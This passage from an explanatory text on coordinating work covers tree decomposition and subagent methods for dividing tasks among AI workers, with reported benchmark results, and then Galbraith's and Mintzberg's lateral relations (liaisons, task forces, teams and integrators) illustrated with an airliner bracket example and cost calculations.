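- delivery date and thickness, because thick plate takes eight weeks to arrive
- thickness and fastener length

A tree decomposition covers the graph with overlapping groups of variables, called bags, and arranges them in a tree. The variables in each constraint must appear together in at least one bag, and the bags that contain a given variable must form a connected part of the tree. Three bags are enough for the bracket: thickness, alloy and hours; thickness, hours and date; and thickness and fastener length. If workers solve each bag and agree on the shared variables, their answers combine into a solution to the whole problem. Alloy and machining hours are in the same bag, so the parent's earlier mistake could not happen.

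The graph's treewidth measures how finely a problem can be divided. It is the size of the largest bag minus one, in the decomposition whose largest bag is smallest. The bracket problem has a treewidth of 2. If every variable constrained every other, all of them would have to share one bag, and dividing the work would achieve nothing. With ten possible values for each variable, a worker with three variables has up to 1,000 combinations to consider, while a worker with six has up to a million.

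Getting the bags to agree can be difficult. In an example from the paper, Alice needs separate meetings with Bob and Charlie. Charlie is free in the morning and the afternoon, but Bob is free only in the afternoon. A worker who sees only Charlie's meeting may choose the afternoon and leave no time for Bob. In a tree of isolated workers, it would be safer for each worker to return every workable option and let the parent choose.

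Zhou and colleagues tested the method on logic puzzles written as stories. A model assigned values to the variables over several rounds. In one condition it saw every constraint, and in the other it saw only those in the same bag as a constraint it had just violated. The narrower view raised the share of puzzles solved from 49.3% to 58.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21.5% to 36.5% for Llama-3-70B. With Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model explores several lines of reasoning, Llama solved 34.8% without any analysis of the constraints. On a set of database queries, tree decomposition scored 56.1% and Tree of Thoughts 50.7%.

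They also compared token use on a smaller sample. Splitting the puzzles into independent sub-questions, without regard to the constraints, solved 22% of them and used 129,000 tokens per puzzle. A single model reasoning straight through also solved 22% but used 24,000 tokens, and tree decomposition solved 29% with 19,000. The percentages would fit a sample of 41 puzzles, so tree decomposition's lead may amount to only three puzzles. But independent splitting used far more tokens than either alternative, which suggests that dividing a problem carelessly can be worse than not dividing it.

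The experiment still differs from factored cognition because the model could see the whole solution so far, and the program told it which constraint it had violated. An isolated worker would have neither piece of information. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary constraint solver could do these puzzles, and that people often can't write out all the constraints of a practical task. A parent that knew all five of the bracket's constraints would already have most of what it needed.

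Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, look at the steps of a task instead of its variables. A subagent is an AI worker that a main agent starts for part of a job. For each pair of steps, they ask whether the later one would go noticeably worse if the agent had no record of the earlier one. If so, the later step depends on the earlier one, and they draw an edge between them in a graph. A bridge is the only edge connecting two parts of the graph. Cutting every bridge leaves subtasks that need to pass very little to each other.

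The saving comes from rereading less. An agent rereads its history at each new step, so ten steps of equal length require 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 units of reading. Two agents with five steps each read 10 units each. If the second also carries one result from the first through all five of its steps, the total is 25. Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting at a bridge never increases the total reading if the designer knows all the steps in advance.

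A working agent has to guess where the bridges will be. Their program, SAIGE, starts a subagent only when it expects a single later step to use the current result and the link to be a bridge. Subagents store their results where others can look them up when needed. The team compared SAIGE with a single agent and three other multi-agent methods, allowing at most four agents. These are the scores with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

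| Type of task | Single agent | Other multi-agent methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| Writing a software library | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the single agent did better on both kinds of coding task, and SAIGE did better on the other two kinds of task. Yuan and colleagues explain this by the number of bridges. Steps in a coding task often depend on many earlier steps, so there are few places to divide the task cleanly, while research and everyday tasks are easier to divide. The scores fit this explanation, but the team proposed it after the runs and published detailed dependency maps for only two of the runs.

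A system trying to compile the game Doom for a simulated processor failed because its plan missed a dependency, as in the alloy example. The plan left out that the build settings depended on the processor's memory layout. This time the agents could keep trying, but one kept changing settings that weren't the problem while another kept rebuilding and testing the game, and neither could break the loop.

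SAIGE scored 71.8 on the everyday tasks with up to four agents and 64.0 with up to six. These tasks had 2.8 bridges on average, enough for about four pieces. Letting subagents start their own subagents, up to three levels deep, cut the four-agent score to 63.2. That is discouraging for factored cognition, which depends on deep trees, although these subagents could do long jobs themselves and had less need to delegate. Preventing SAIGE's agents from looking up information when they needed it lowered the score to 66.2, so its results don't show what fully isolated workers could do.

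The two methods would divide the bracket problem differently. Fastener length depends only on thickness, so the link between them is a bridge, and a separate worker could handle fastener length. The other four variables form a loop, which has no bridge because they stay connected when any one link is cut. Yuan's approach would give all four to one worker, while Zhou's would split them between two workers who both have a say in thickness and hours. The coding company Cursor rules out such overlap for its agents by forbidding two subtrees to decide the same question. Overlap keeps each worker's share small but requires the workers to agree on the variables they both decide, and lateral relations might be worth the overhead there.

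### When lateral relations are worth their cost

A designer can work through the remedies in this order:

1. Compare load with capacity for each decision maker. If the delays are acceptable, change nothing.
2. Estimate the price of slack. If a later date or a rougher answer would do, plan for it and tell whoever is waiting. Also check whether a supply contract or a clearer request would prevent the exceptions.
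3. List which groups each exception affects. If most exceptions fall within a few clusters, and each cluster can do without shared specialists, regroup the work. In a tree, divide the question along the same lines.
4. For the exceptions that still cross groups, ask whether everyone would read the same figures in the same way. If so, improve the reports to the manager or parent.
5. Consider lateral relations for what remains, and compare the cost of people's time with the cost of leaving the decision where it is.

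At $100 per hour of staff time, settling a case laterally costs $80 if it takes two people 24 minutes and $300 if it takes three people an hour. Either cost is small for an airliner program where fabrication keeps making cracked brackets until someone decides. A job shop with eleven spare days on every order may do better to let the question wait.

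## Setting up direct contact and liaison roles

Once a firm decides that departments should settle some exceptions themselves, it has to choose how. Galbraith ranked seven lateral relations it can use, each of which can handle more information than the one before it and takes more resources to run.

| Device | How people reach a decision | What it adds to the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | Two managers who share a problem settle it | Their time on each case |
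| Liaison role | One person carries communication between two departments | Part or all of a job |
| Task force | A temporary group has a member from each affected department | Meetings until the group solves the problem |
| Team | A permanent group does the same | Regular meetings |
| Integrator | Someone coordinates several departments' joint decisions without commanding them | A manager's salary |
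| Linking manager | An integrator also has formal power, such as control of a budget | Some of the department heads' power |
| Matrix | Some people answer to two superiors | A second line of management |

A firm adds these devices to the ones it already has, so a company with a matrix still relies on direct contact, such as phone calls. Mintzberg, in *The Structuring of Organizations* (1979), shortened the list to four. He merged task forces with teams and integrators with linking managers, and dropped direct contact because it isn't part of the formal structure. He thought a bureaucracy can adopt the milder devices and remain one, while integrators and matrices upset its established way of working. A firm that is unsure how much coordination it needs therefore risks less by starting with the milder devices near the top of the table.

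According to Mintzberg, liaison devices suit work that is specialized, complex and interdependent. Departments that don't depend on each other have little to discuss, and if the work is simple, a rule or a shared boss can coordinate it.

### Direct contact

Galbraith's example of direct contact is a foreman who finds a problem on the shop floor and calls the design engineer. Suppose the fabrication foreman in the airliner factory can't drill one of the bracket's holes because it is too close to a bend. The foreman calls the designer, who asks how much room the drill needs, moves the hole four millimeters and issues a new drawing that afternoon. Referring the problem to the general manager would have taken longer, and the general manager probably knows less about drilling.

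Direct contact takes little preparation. The foreman has to know whom to call, so each drawing should carry the designer's name and number. Both their bosses have to accept that such calls don't go behind their backs, and should say so. Mintzberg cites research by Hage and colleagues, who found that organizations with more extensive job descriptions had fewer unscheduled conversations between people of equal rank in different departments. Mintzberg concluded that bureaucratic organizations have less need for informal communication. But people with closely defined jobs may also feel it isn't their place to call another department.

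### When a liaison costs less

Each call between departments interrupts two people, who have to explain their side of the problem from the beginning. If two departments call each other many times a week, a liaison who already knows both can settle these questions faster.

Suppose a case settled by direct contact takes one hour of managers' time, half an hour on each side. A liaison needs only 0.4 hours per case, but also spends 10 hours a week keeping informed, by reading drawings, walking through the shop and sitting in on both departments' meetings. With n cases a week, the two arrangements cost the same when

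n = 0.4n + 10

so n = 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 cases a week.

| Cases a week | Direct contact (hours) | Liaison (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 12 |
| 17 | 17 | 16.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 26 |
| 75 | 75 | 40 |

The result depends heavily on whether the liaison can settle cases alone. If each case still takes ten minutes from a manager on each side, the liaison saves only 0.27 hours per case, and the break-even point rises to about 38 cases. The calculation also assumes that the liaison has other useful work to do. A full-time liaison with 17 cases a week is busy for 17 hours, and if the other 23 are idle, direct contact takes far fewer paid hours.

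The choice of which groups to connect also matters. In the 64-worker example, about 244 cases a week cross between the top manager's four branches. That is about 41 cases for each of the six pairs of branches, well above the break-even point. If the firm instead appointed liaisons between the small groups under the first-line managers, the same cases would be spread over 96 pairs of groups in different branches, with two or three cases a week for each pair. A liaison between branches handles more cases but must also follow the work of 32 people, which could easily take more than 10 hours a week.

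Even between large departments, the number of pairs grows quickly. Eight departments make 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs. With a liaison for each pair, the firm would spend 280 hours a week, the working time of seven people, just keeping the liaisons informed. So a firm should appoint liaisons only for its busiest pairs.

Even a full set of liaisons would cope badly with a problem like the cracked bracket. The problem affects at least four departments, which could need up to six separate agreements, and each could disrupt the others. Problems that involve many departments call for a task force.

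### Where the liaison sits

A liaison often belongs to one department and works in another. Mintzberg gives two examples. Galbraith's engineering liaison belongs to the engineering department but sits in the plant, where problems with a design show up. The purchase engineer, whom George Strauss described in the early 1960s, reports to the purchasing department but spends most of the time among the engineers, and so can suggest an easier-to-buy component before they have finished the design and become reluctant to change it.

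Where the liaison should sit depends on when problems are easiest to deal with. A design engineer in the fabrication shop would hear at once that the drill doesn't fit. A fabrication specialist in the design office might have noticed the misplaced hole before anyone issued the drawing, but wouldn't see a problem that appears only when workers bend the metal.

Each department then has to tell the liaison things that it normally keeps to itself. Design has to show unfinished drawings and say which dimensions might still change. Fabrication has to admit which machines are behind schedule and which tolerances it can't reliably hold. Either side could use such facts against the other in an argument about blame or budgets, so the two department heads should agree beforehand on what the liaison may see and what he or she may repeat.

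They also need to agree on what the liaison can settle. The factory's targets for weight, space and delivery date provide a natural boundary:

- **Settle** a change that stays within the targets and affects only the two departments, such as moving the hole.
- **Ask first** if the change affects a third department. A thicker bracket needs longer fasteners, so assembly has to agree.
- **Refer upward** any change that would break a target, and any question on which the two sides still disagree after two days.

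For each case, the liaison should log the question, the agreement, the reason for it, who else needs to know and when they heard. If each entry takes two minutes, 17 cases a week take about half an hour. The log also gives the case count for the break-even calculation. If the same question keeps coming up, the departments can write a rule for it.

### Influence without authority

A liaison can't give orders, but Mintzberg argued that the role brings considerable informal power because so much information passes through it. Purchase engineers, for instance, gain influence by helping the engineers choose components and write clearer specifications, and by speeding up deliveries of laboratory supplies. The engineers then become more willing to listen to purchasing's concerns.

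Mintzberg also reports a finding by Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch that liaisons succeed through specialized knowledge rather than status. Successful liaisons developed goals, time horizons and ways of dealing with people that were about midway between those of the two departments. A firm choosing a liaison between design and fabrication should therefore prefer a machinist who can follow a stress calculation to a senior manager who can't.

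A liaison's influence can also come from ties to powerful people. Mintzberg retells the story of an accountant at a manufacturing plant, whom the sociologist Melville Dalton called Rees. Rees saw the job as protecting head office's control of the budget. At one meeting, a manager proposed dropping the plant's maintenance incentives as too much trouble. Rees had no authority over the matter, but declared that head office had put the system in and the plant was going to make it work. The meeting ended in embarrassment, and the plant's executives came to treat Rees as an unofficial spokesman for head office. The plant may have lost a useful discussion about whether the incentives worked. If a liaison mostly carries one side's wishes to the other, people will start hiding their problems from that person.

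### One go-between or many conversations

The break-even calculation counts hours, but a liaison could save hours and still make the work worse. Michael Tushman looked into this by studying how information enters research laboratories. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Managing the Innovation Process* summarize his 1977 account as a two-step process in which technical staff talk to the colleagues whom everyone consults, and those colleagues talk to people outside the organization.

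Katz and Tushman (1979), in *Communication Patterns, Project Performance and Task Characteristics*, compared such go-betweens with direct contact. They studied 61 projects in one company's laboratory, which employed about 350 engineers and scientists. Each person listed everyone they had spoken to about work on one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, and the response rate was 93%. Managers rated the technical performance of the projects they knew on a seven-point scale. Katz and Tushman also measured how unevenly contacts were spread among a project's members, since a very uneven spread suggests that a few people communicate on behalf of the rest.

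Across all the projects, those that communicated more did not get better ratings. Ratings depended on who handled the communication, and the best arrangement differed by type of work. Development projects, which created new products, got higher ratings when contact with areas such as manufacturing and marketing was spread widely among their members. Technical service projects, which improved existing products, got higher ratings when a few people handled most of the contact with the rest of the laboratory.

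This complicates the break-even rule, which favors a liaison for a new wing because it will produce more questions between design and fabrication than a small change to an old one. Yet widespread conversation seemed to help most on new products. A firm might therefore accept the extra hours of direct contact on a new design and appoint a liaison for modifications. The evidence isn't strong enough to insist on this, because Katz and Tushman acknowledged that successful projects may attract conversation rather than result from it, and they tested many relationships on only about 20 projects of each type.

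Katz and Tushman, in *External Communication and Project Performance* (1979), studied the same laboratory's contacts outside the company. They defined a gatekeeper as someone in the top fifth both for contacts within their own department and for contacts outside the company. The 20 projects with a gatekeeper had an average rating of 4.70, and the 40 without one averaged 4.53, a difference that could easily be chance. But when projects were separated by type, having a gatekeeper went with better ratings in development projects (a correlation of 0.51) and worse ratings in research projects (−0.47).

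Katz and Tushman attributed this to language. A scientist shares terms and methods with scientists elsewhere, so a go-between only adds a step. A development engineer thinks in terms of the company's own products and procedures, which outsiders don't know, and so needs a translator. This would also explain why development projects did well when a gatekeeper handled outside contacts but contact within the firm was widespread, since people in the same firm have more vocabulary in common. By the same reasoning, a liaison is most useful between two departments that describe the same problem differently.

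The gatekeepers also seem to have helped their colleagues talk to outsiders themselves. In the eight development projects with a gatekeeper, the correlation between the other members' outside contacts and the project's rating was 0.55. In the fifteen without one, it was −0.21, excluding the supervisor's contacts. These small samples suggest that a liaison should introduce people and explain each side's terms rather than insist on carrying every message. Rank did not substitute for this skill, since development and technical service projects tended to have lower ratings when supervisors who weren't gatekeepers had more outside contact.

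### Changing needs and mistaken estimates

The best way to coordinate two departments can change during a project. Adler (1995), in *Interdepartmental Interdependence and Coordination*, studied development projects in nine operations that made printed circuit boards and four that made hydraulic tubing for aircraft. He classed the coordination between design and manufacturing as standards, schedules, mutual adaptation or teams. Each could occur before the project, during the design of the product and its manufacturing process, or during manufacturing, which makes twelve mechanisms. In the airliner factory, a rule about the smallest allowable bend would be a standard set before the project, a date for fabrication to review the drawings would be a schedule during design, and the foreman's phone call would be mutual adaptation during manufacturing.

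Adler argued that a firm should use the cheapest mechanism that can handle its uncertainty about whether the product fits the manufacturing process. He proposed that the choice among the four modes depends on how new the problem is, and the phase needing the most effort depends on how far people can analyze the problem. For example, if engineers can calculate whether a new alloy will crack when bent, they can settle the question during design. If they can only find out by bending some, much of the coordination has to wait for manufacturing, and a liaison who sat in the design office should move to the shop. Adler built the scheme from these thirteen operations, so they illustrate his hypotheses but don't test them.

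Managers may also misjudge how much their departments depend on each other. Sherman and Keller (2011), in *Suboptimal Assessment of Interunit Task Interdependence*, compared perceived with underlying interdependence between units of a global logistics organization. The larger the error, the further the units' way of coordinating was from the most suitable one. Such mismatches occurred in over 30% of cases, and larger mismatches went with poorer coordination.

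Before appointing a liaison, a firm can ask each department separately how many questions it has for the other in a week, and check the answers against two weeks of notes. If design says five and fabrication says thirty, design may be overlooking problems that fabrication has been working around.

### How these arrangements fail

The designer and the foreman may agree on a change without telling assembly, which finds out when its fasteners are too short. The main sign of this problem is that people learn about a change by handling the altered part. Another is that the log's entry for who else needs to know stays blank for weeks. The liaison can send every department a short weekly list of agreements, but should still ask affected departments first, because the list may arrive after fabrication has cut the metal. Direct contact carries the same risk, and is harder to check because busy managers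 seldom keep notes of phone calls.

Cases can also queue up behind a liaison. With a 40-hour week and 10 hours spent keeping informed, the liaison has time for 75 cases a week, or 15 a day. By the queueing formula, if 12 cases arrive a day, each takes an average of a third of a day, including waiting. If 14 arrive, each takes a full day on average. A liaison under pressure will be tempted to skip the meetings and shop visits, which reduces the backlog for a while but makes the answers worse. Managers should watch the age of the oldest open case and whether people have started to call each other directly again. Those calls may be a sensible way to relieve the liaison, as long as someone records the result.

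Translation errors are harder to notice. Katz and Tushman pointed out that a group's private vocabulary lets its members say a lot in a few words, but leads outsiders to misread them. Suppose the foreman tells the liaison that the new plate "won't take the bend", meaning that it cracks at the radius on the drawing. The liaison tells design that the alloy is unsuitable, and design spends a week looking for another when a wider bend would have been enough. Misunderstood cases come back and lengthen the queue, as they do with a manager's decisions. To catch such errors, the liaison can ask each side to write down the agreement in its own words. If the two versions differ, the foreman and the designer should talk to each other while the liaison listens.

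Finally, a liaison who sits in another department can lose touch with their own. Katz and Tushman noted earlier evidence that people with many outside contacts but weak connections to their own colleagues are often isolated and perform poorly. An engineer in the plant may know exactly why the brackets crack, but that helps little if the design office has stopped asking.

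## Setting up task forces, teams and integrators

A thicker bracket would affect five departments, from product design to testing, which is too many for liaisons to coordinate two at a time. The next four of Galbraith's devices bring all the affected departments into one decision. A task force does this for a single problem and then disbands, so a firm that keeps facing similar problems needs a permanent team. If no department head is the obvious leader for the team, the firm can appoint an integrator. If the departments can ignore the integrator, the firm can give the integrator formal power, which makes the integrator a linking manager.

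For each device, a firm should settle four things before the first meeting. These are reasonable starting points for the airliner factory:

| Device | Members | Duration | If members disagree | What members may commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task force | One from each affected department | Until it solves the problem or reaches its deadline | The leader chooses within set limits, or takes two options to the general manager | Hours and money, up to a limit for this problem |
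| Team | The same, with named deputies | Permanent, with a review every six months | As for a task force | Standing limits |
| Integrator | The team and a coordinator from outside its departments | As long as the product needs joint decisions | The integrator takes the options to the general manager | Standing limits |
| Linking manager | The same, but the coordinator has formal power | The same | The linking manager chooses, on matters the budget covers | Hours that the linking manager pays for |

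### Task forces

In one company that Galbraith described, a foreman with a problem on the assembly floor called the process engineer and people from the laboratory and quality control. If the problem involved a part from a supplier, the foreman also called purchasing. The group worked out a solution, and its members went back to their normal duties. An aerospace firm set up such groups more formally. When a serious problem came up in its weekly design review, the firm appointed a group with a deadline and a limit on what it could decide.

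The informal version works for problems that people can solve by looking at the part together. The bracket problem needs the formal version because the solution will cost money and may change a delivery date. The general manager could write the terms in a few lines: within two weeks, find a bracket that passes the vibration test and fits the existing space, spending no more than $50,000 on tooling and scrap.

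Choosing members is harder. The head of fabrication can promise machine time but may not know how the shop drills this bracket, while the machinist who drills it can't promise anything. It is usually easier to give the person with the knowledge temporary authority than to teach the person with authority the details. The head of fabrication might let the machinist commit up to 60 machine hours, and the head of materials might let a buyer commit $20,000 for plate. The heads should be reachable while the group meets, so that the machinist can call for approval if the best solution needs 80 machine hours.

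Groups like this also have to be small. Mintzberg expected firms that rely on these devices to have smaller units, because informal coordination works best face to face. Five members form ten pairs who may need to understand each other, and ten members form 45. A department should therefore send someone only if the decision could change its work. The other departments can read the result.

Agreement is worth some effort because each member has to persuade their own department. But if the group needs unanimity, whoever loses most from the change can block it. Assembly, for example, might refuse a change that means reworking 30 finished wings. The terms can let the leader overrule assembly if the solution stays within the limits and the leader records the objection. If no solution stays within the limits, the leader takes the best two to the general manager, who still has to decide but now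 has figures that five departments have checked against each other.

The task force ends when the new bracket passes its test or the two weeks run out. If time runs out first, the general manager has to decide whether to extend the deadline. One member, probably the designer, should stay responsible for the bracket afterwards, so that someone handles any problems that appear after the group disbands.

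### Teams

When the same five people meet every week about a new problem with an aircraft's wing, writing new task force terms each time is a waste. Boeing had a permanent production planning team for each section of the aircraft. The wing team's members came from engineering, industrial engineering, production control, manufacturing and quality control. Plastics companies formed similar committees around product lines. Specialists stayed in their own departments, but each team covered things that had to fit together, which gives a firm some of the benefits of a self-contained unit. A simple rule would be to form a permanent team once a third task force in six months has mostly the same members.

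A permanent group's meeting schedule affects how long questions wait for an answer. With one meeting a week, a question that comes up at a random time waits an average of two and a half working days. Two evenly spaced meetings halve the wait, even if the total meeting time stays the same. Each member should also have a deputy who can fill in during vacations and has the same authority to commit the department.

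Some standing committees don't make decisions. Mintzberg cites research by Holden and colleagues, who found between one and six high-level committees in virtually every firm they studied. One company's committee met monthly to review what the board had done and hear reports from vice-presidents, and its chief executive described it as essentially a way to communicate. Such a committee may be useful, but it doesn't reduce the number of exceptions the general manager has to handle. A team that has settled nothing in its last three meetings has become this kind of committee, and at the six-month review it should be either closed or given something to decide.

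When most of a team's decisions depend on one department, the member from that department can lead the team. For a new wing, the leader might be the designer at first and the fabrication member once production starts. This stops working when decisions depend about equally on several departments, because members from the other departments can suspect the leader of favoring the leader's own department.

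### Integrators

Mintzberg takes an example of this problem from Leonard Sayles, a management scholar. Ellen Fisher is a product manager who has to launch a new soap. Market research wants to run its standard test in two cities, but this would push the launch past September 1. If the soap is ready by then, sales expects to win a large chain store whose current contract is about to expire. Manufacturing won't commit to filling the order by that date, because it has to fit new products in with everything else it makes.

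Each department has a good reason for its position, and Fisher can't give orders to any of them. She has to find out how much each requirement matters and which ones could change. Market research might accept a test in one city, or manufacturing might produce part of the order early. The head of sales could have run the same negotiation, but market research would have expected a decision against the test. A product manager like Fisher is responsible for the whole product, including a launch that fails because nobody tested the soap.

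Galbraith described three ways an integrator can influence people without commanding them. The first is through contacts, since an integrator has access to the general manager and hears from several departments. The second is through trust, which comes from knowing the work and putting the firm's goals above any one department's. The third is by managing how the group reaches its decision instead of making the decision alone. For example, an integrator can listen to a proposal in marketing's terms and explain it in engineering's. This lets the departments keep the differences in language and attitude that make them good at their own work.

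Mintzberg, adapting a scheme from Paterson, divides a decision into five stages: collecting information, advising, choosing, authorizing the choice and carrying it out. An integrator without formal power mainly collects information and advises. That can be enough to settle the outcome, because a group won't choose an option it never hears about and will rarely choose one that its best-informed member calls impossible. But this expert power depends on being right. If the integrator assures fabrication that the new plate will bend and it cracks, fabrication will trust the next assurance less. Expert power may also take months to earn, whereas a general manager can grant formal power quickly.

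Galbraith thought good integrators were hard to find and that nobody yet knew how to train them. He looked for people who had a strong need for good relations with others and who could work between two groups in conflict, accepted by both without joining either. A firm could ask each department separately for a list of people it would accept, and start with anyone who appears on every list.

Integrators usually look after a product in a firm organized by specialty, but they can also look after a specialty in a firm organized by project. Galbraith described a data-processing department organized by project. It delivered on time, but the technical quality was poor, morale was low and many programmers left. The department kept its project structure and added two integrators, one for systems analysts and one for programmers. They looked after people's skills and agreed with the project managers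 on who would work on what. Both were experts in their field, so people respected their judgment. A firm can therefore decide what an integrator should represent by asking what its present structure neglects.

### Adding formal power

Persuasion works less well when a product needs a department to do something that hurts the department's own results. Sayles observed that a new product disrupts the routines that make each department efficient, so departments are always tempted to return to them. Galbraith proposed giving the integrator more power over money, in three steps. Suppose the factory plans to spend $10 million on the wing next year.

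1. **Approving budgets.** The departments draw up their budgets as before, but need the integrator's approval. The integrator can now reject a fabrication budget with no money for new tooling. But the plans are already complete, so a rejection means reopening them.
2. **Starting the budget process.** The integrator writes the first draft, and the departments approve it. The tooling is in the plan from the beginning, and fabrication has to argue for taking it out.
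3. **Holding the money.** The integrator receives the $10 million and buys what the wing needs from the specialist departments. If fabrication can't promise machine time in March, the integrator may be able to pay another plant.

In Paterson's scheme, the first step gives the integrator a share of authorizing, the second a share of advising and choosing, and the third most of the choosing. At all three steps, the department heads hire, evaluate and direct their own people. If they had to share that authority too, the firm would have a matrix. Mintzberg differs slightly from Galbraith in counting some formal power over decisions as part of any integrating manager's job.

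After the third step, a foreman who bills the wing program for machine time may become less willing to answer a quick question from someone with no budget. Linking managers also compete with each other. If the wing and tail managers both want the same machine in the same week, both can pay, so someone else has to decide, perhaps the head of fabrication or, if the two managers won't accept that, the general manager. A firm should therefore stop at the first step that gets the tooling into the plan.

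Customers sometimes require a firm to appoint an integrator. Holden and colleagues reported that a company needed a project manager to win almost any sizable government contract, because the agency wanted one person to deal with. Such a firm may appoint a strong integrator before its internal exceptions would justify one.

### Lawrence and Lorsch's comparison

The best-known evidence that uncertain work needs more of these devices comes from *Organization and Environment* (1967), in which Lawrence and Lorsch compared six plastics firms, two packaged food firms and two container firms. The plastics firms depended on new products and processes, while the container firms made much the same thing every year and competed on delivery and quality.

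Lawrence and Lorsch measured two features of each organization. The first, differentiation, was how much the departments differed in the formality of their structure, their goals, their time horizons, and whether their members cared more about the task or about relationships. Research chemists, for example, may wait years to learn whether an idea was good, while a production supervisor sees results by the end of the shift. The second, integration, was the quality of collaboration between departments that had to work together. Managers rated it for each pair of these departments.

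Differentiation makes collaboration harder, because the chemist and the supervisor have less in common. Lawrence and Lorsch found that the most successful plastics firm nevertheless had a lot of both, and that it relied on an elaborate set of devices to manage this. Galbraith put the most successful firm from each industry in a table to support his own theory. These are his figures, with Lawrence and Lorsch's differentiation scores from Mintzberg's account:

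| Firm | New products in the last ten years | Differentiation | Main devices beyond direct contact | Integrators as a share of managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastics | 35% | 10.7 | Teams at three levels and an integrating department | 22% |
| Food | 20% | 8.0 | Task forces and integrators | 17% |
| Container | 0% | 5.7 | None | 0% |

The pattern is what Galbraith's theory predicts. It also shows that a successful firm can do without integrators, so they aren't simply a mark of good management. But if the share of integrators had nothing to do with new products, three firms would still rank in the same order on both one time in six. The firms also differed in their technology, customers and much else. Integrators may also be a cause of new products, since part of their job is to get new products through reluctant departments. The table covers only successful firms, so we can't use it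 to check whether unsuccessful ones had the wrong number of integrators. The comparisons within each industry are more useful for that, but food and containers had only two firms each.

Lawrence and Lorsch's measure of integration may also be flawed. Mintzberg thought that, although they defined integration broadly, in practice they gave most weight to how much a firm used lateral devices. To the extent that he was right, a firm with many integrators would count as well integrated even if its departments didn't work well together.

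Lawrence and Lorsch found that successful integrators resembled successful liaisons in their outlook and expertise. These integrators also felt that their rewards depended on how well the whole product did. The better firms tended to bring disagreements into the open and work through them. Lawrence and Lorsch called this confrontation, and contrasted it with smoothing a conflict over or forcing a decision through.

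### Later tests

The finding about confrontation is less certain than it first seemed. Fry, Kidron and colleagues (1980), in *A Constructive Replication of the Lawrence and Lorsch Conflict Resolution Methodology*, gave the questionnaire to another sample of managers. If confronting, smoothing and forcing are three distinct habits, a manager who agrees with one statement about forcing should tend to agree with the others, and the answers should fall into three clusters. Fry and colleagues tried several forms of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such clusters, and none gave a clear result. They concluded that there was serious doubt about the scale's validity and about what business schools taught on resolving conflict. Bringing disagreements into the open may still help an integrator, but Lawrence and Lorsch's questionnaire is poor evidence that it does.

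This result does not challenge the link between uncertainty and lateral devices, but other researchers questioned Lawrence and Lorsch's use of managers' perceptions to measure uncertainty. In 1973, Tosi, Aldag and Storey compared managers' answers on Lawrence and Lorsch's scales with objective measures of volatility and found no significant correlation. In 1982, Snyder and Glueck used industry analysts' judgments as the outside measure and found positive correlations. If managers' perceptions are unreliable, a firm could appoint integrators because its managers feel harried, even though its work has become no less predictable. Galbraith's new-product figures avoid this particular problem, as does a count of exceptions.

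Uncertainty may also be only part of the explanation. In *Toward a Theory of Organizational Integration*, Castañer and Ketokivi (2018) argued that the best combination of devices depends on how departments rely on each other. Their interdependence is pooled if they only draw on the same resources, such as a budget, and sequential if one uses what the other makes, as assembly uses fabrication's brackets. It is reciprocal if each department's decisions keep changing the other's, as when test results change the design and the new design needs another test. The successful plastics firm may have needed its integrators because research, production and sales were reciprocally interdependent. A container firm with the same interdependence might need them too, even with few new products. The paper doesn't test this theory, but it gives a designer a reason to look at the links between departments as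 well as the number of exceptions.

The evidence supports adding devices as the amount of uncertain, interdependent work increases, but it gives no formula for how many to add, and the 22% is not a target.

### The cost in managers and meetings

The 64-worker organization has 21 managers. It would also need five or six integrators at the plastics firm's ratio, or about four at the food firm's. With staff time at $100 an hour, five full-time integrators cost $20,000 a week, not counting the time of the people they meet. Mintzberg cites a study by Middleton in which several companies that introduced project structures ended up with significantly more departments, vice-presidents, directors and second-line supervisors.

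Teams take fewer resources to set up, but their meetings use staff time. Suppose a five-person team and the general manager would each need 24 minutes for a case. The team would use 120 minutes of staff time. A referral would use 124, made up of the general manager's 24 minutes and 20 minutes for each of the five departments to write up its side, so the team would save only four minutes. If the team needs 40 minutes per case, or invites people whom the case doesn't affect, it uses more staff time than a referral would.

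Whether the team is worthwhile then depends on how busy the general manager is. Suppose the team takes over 7.5 cases a week, or 1.5 a day, which requires three hours of meetings. With a load of 19.5 cases a day and a capacity of 20, the general manager's average delay falls from two days to half a day, which benefits the other 90 cases that week and easily justifies the meetings. With a load of 10 a day, the delay falls only from 48 minutes to 42, so the team is of little use.

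The firm should therefore compare meeting hours with the referral time they replace, and then check how the backlog changes. It should also check how long the team's own cases wait. With weekly meetings, they wait two and a half days on average, longer than they would have waited for the general manager even at a load of 19.5. Members should call each other about urgent cases between meetings.

### Signs of trouble

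If members lack authority, meetings end with several people promising to check with their boss, and the group adds a step to the hierarchy without removing one. Other signs of missing authority are that a department sends someone different each time, or that its head reopens an agreement the next day. Replacing the member seldom helps. The head has to say what the member can commit to, or else should attend in person.

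A task force that should have ended tends to take on new subjects. The bracket group finishes the bracket, moves on to fasteners because everyone is already in the room, and six months later is discussing matters unrelated to either. Its leader may enjoy the access to the general manager, and members may find it awkward to propose closing it. If extending the deadline requires the general manager's signature, someone has to justify each extension. If fastener problems keep coming up, the firm can openly form a team to handle them, with the right departments on it.

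An integrator who takes sides is harder to spot, because some decisions should favor the same department several times in a row. A clearer sign is one department taking its problems straight to the general manager instead of the integrator, or starting to withhold information, as people at Dalton's plant might have done with Rees. The general manager also gets much of their information from the integrator. Mintzberg cites studies of staff experts who deliberately slanted their advice to get the decision they wanted, and an integrator could do the same when summarizing the departments' positions. To check, the general manager can ask each department for a few lines on its position and judge whether its head would recognize the integrator's version.

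Some integrators come to favor one department without meaning to. One who came from engineering, sits with the engineers and eats lunch with them will find their arguments easier to follow. Moving the integrator's desk to the shop for part of the week may help. So might basing the integrator's evaluation on how the wing turns out, with engineering and fabrication given an equal say.

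## Building a matrix and judging whether it works

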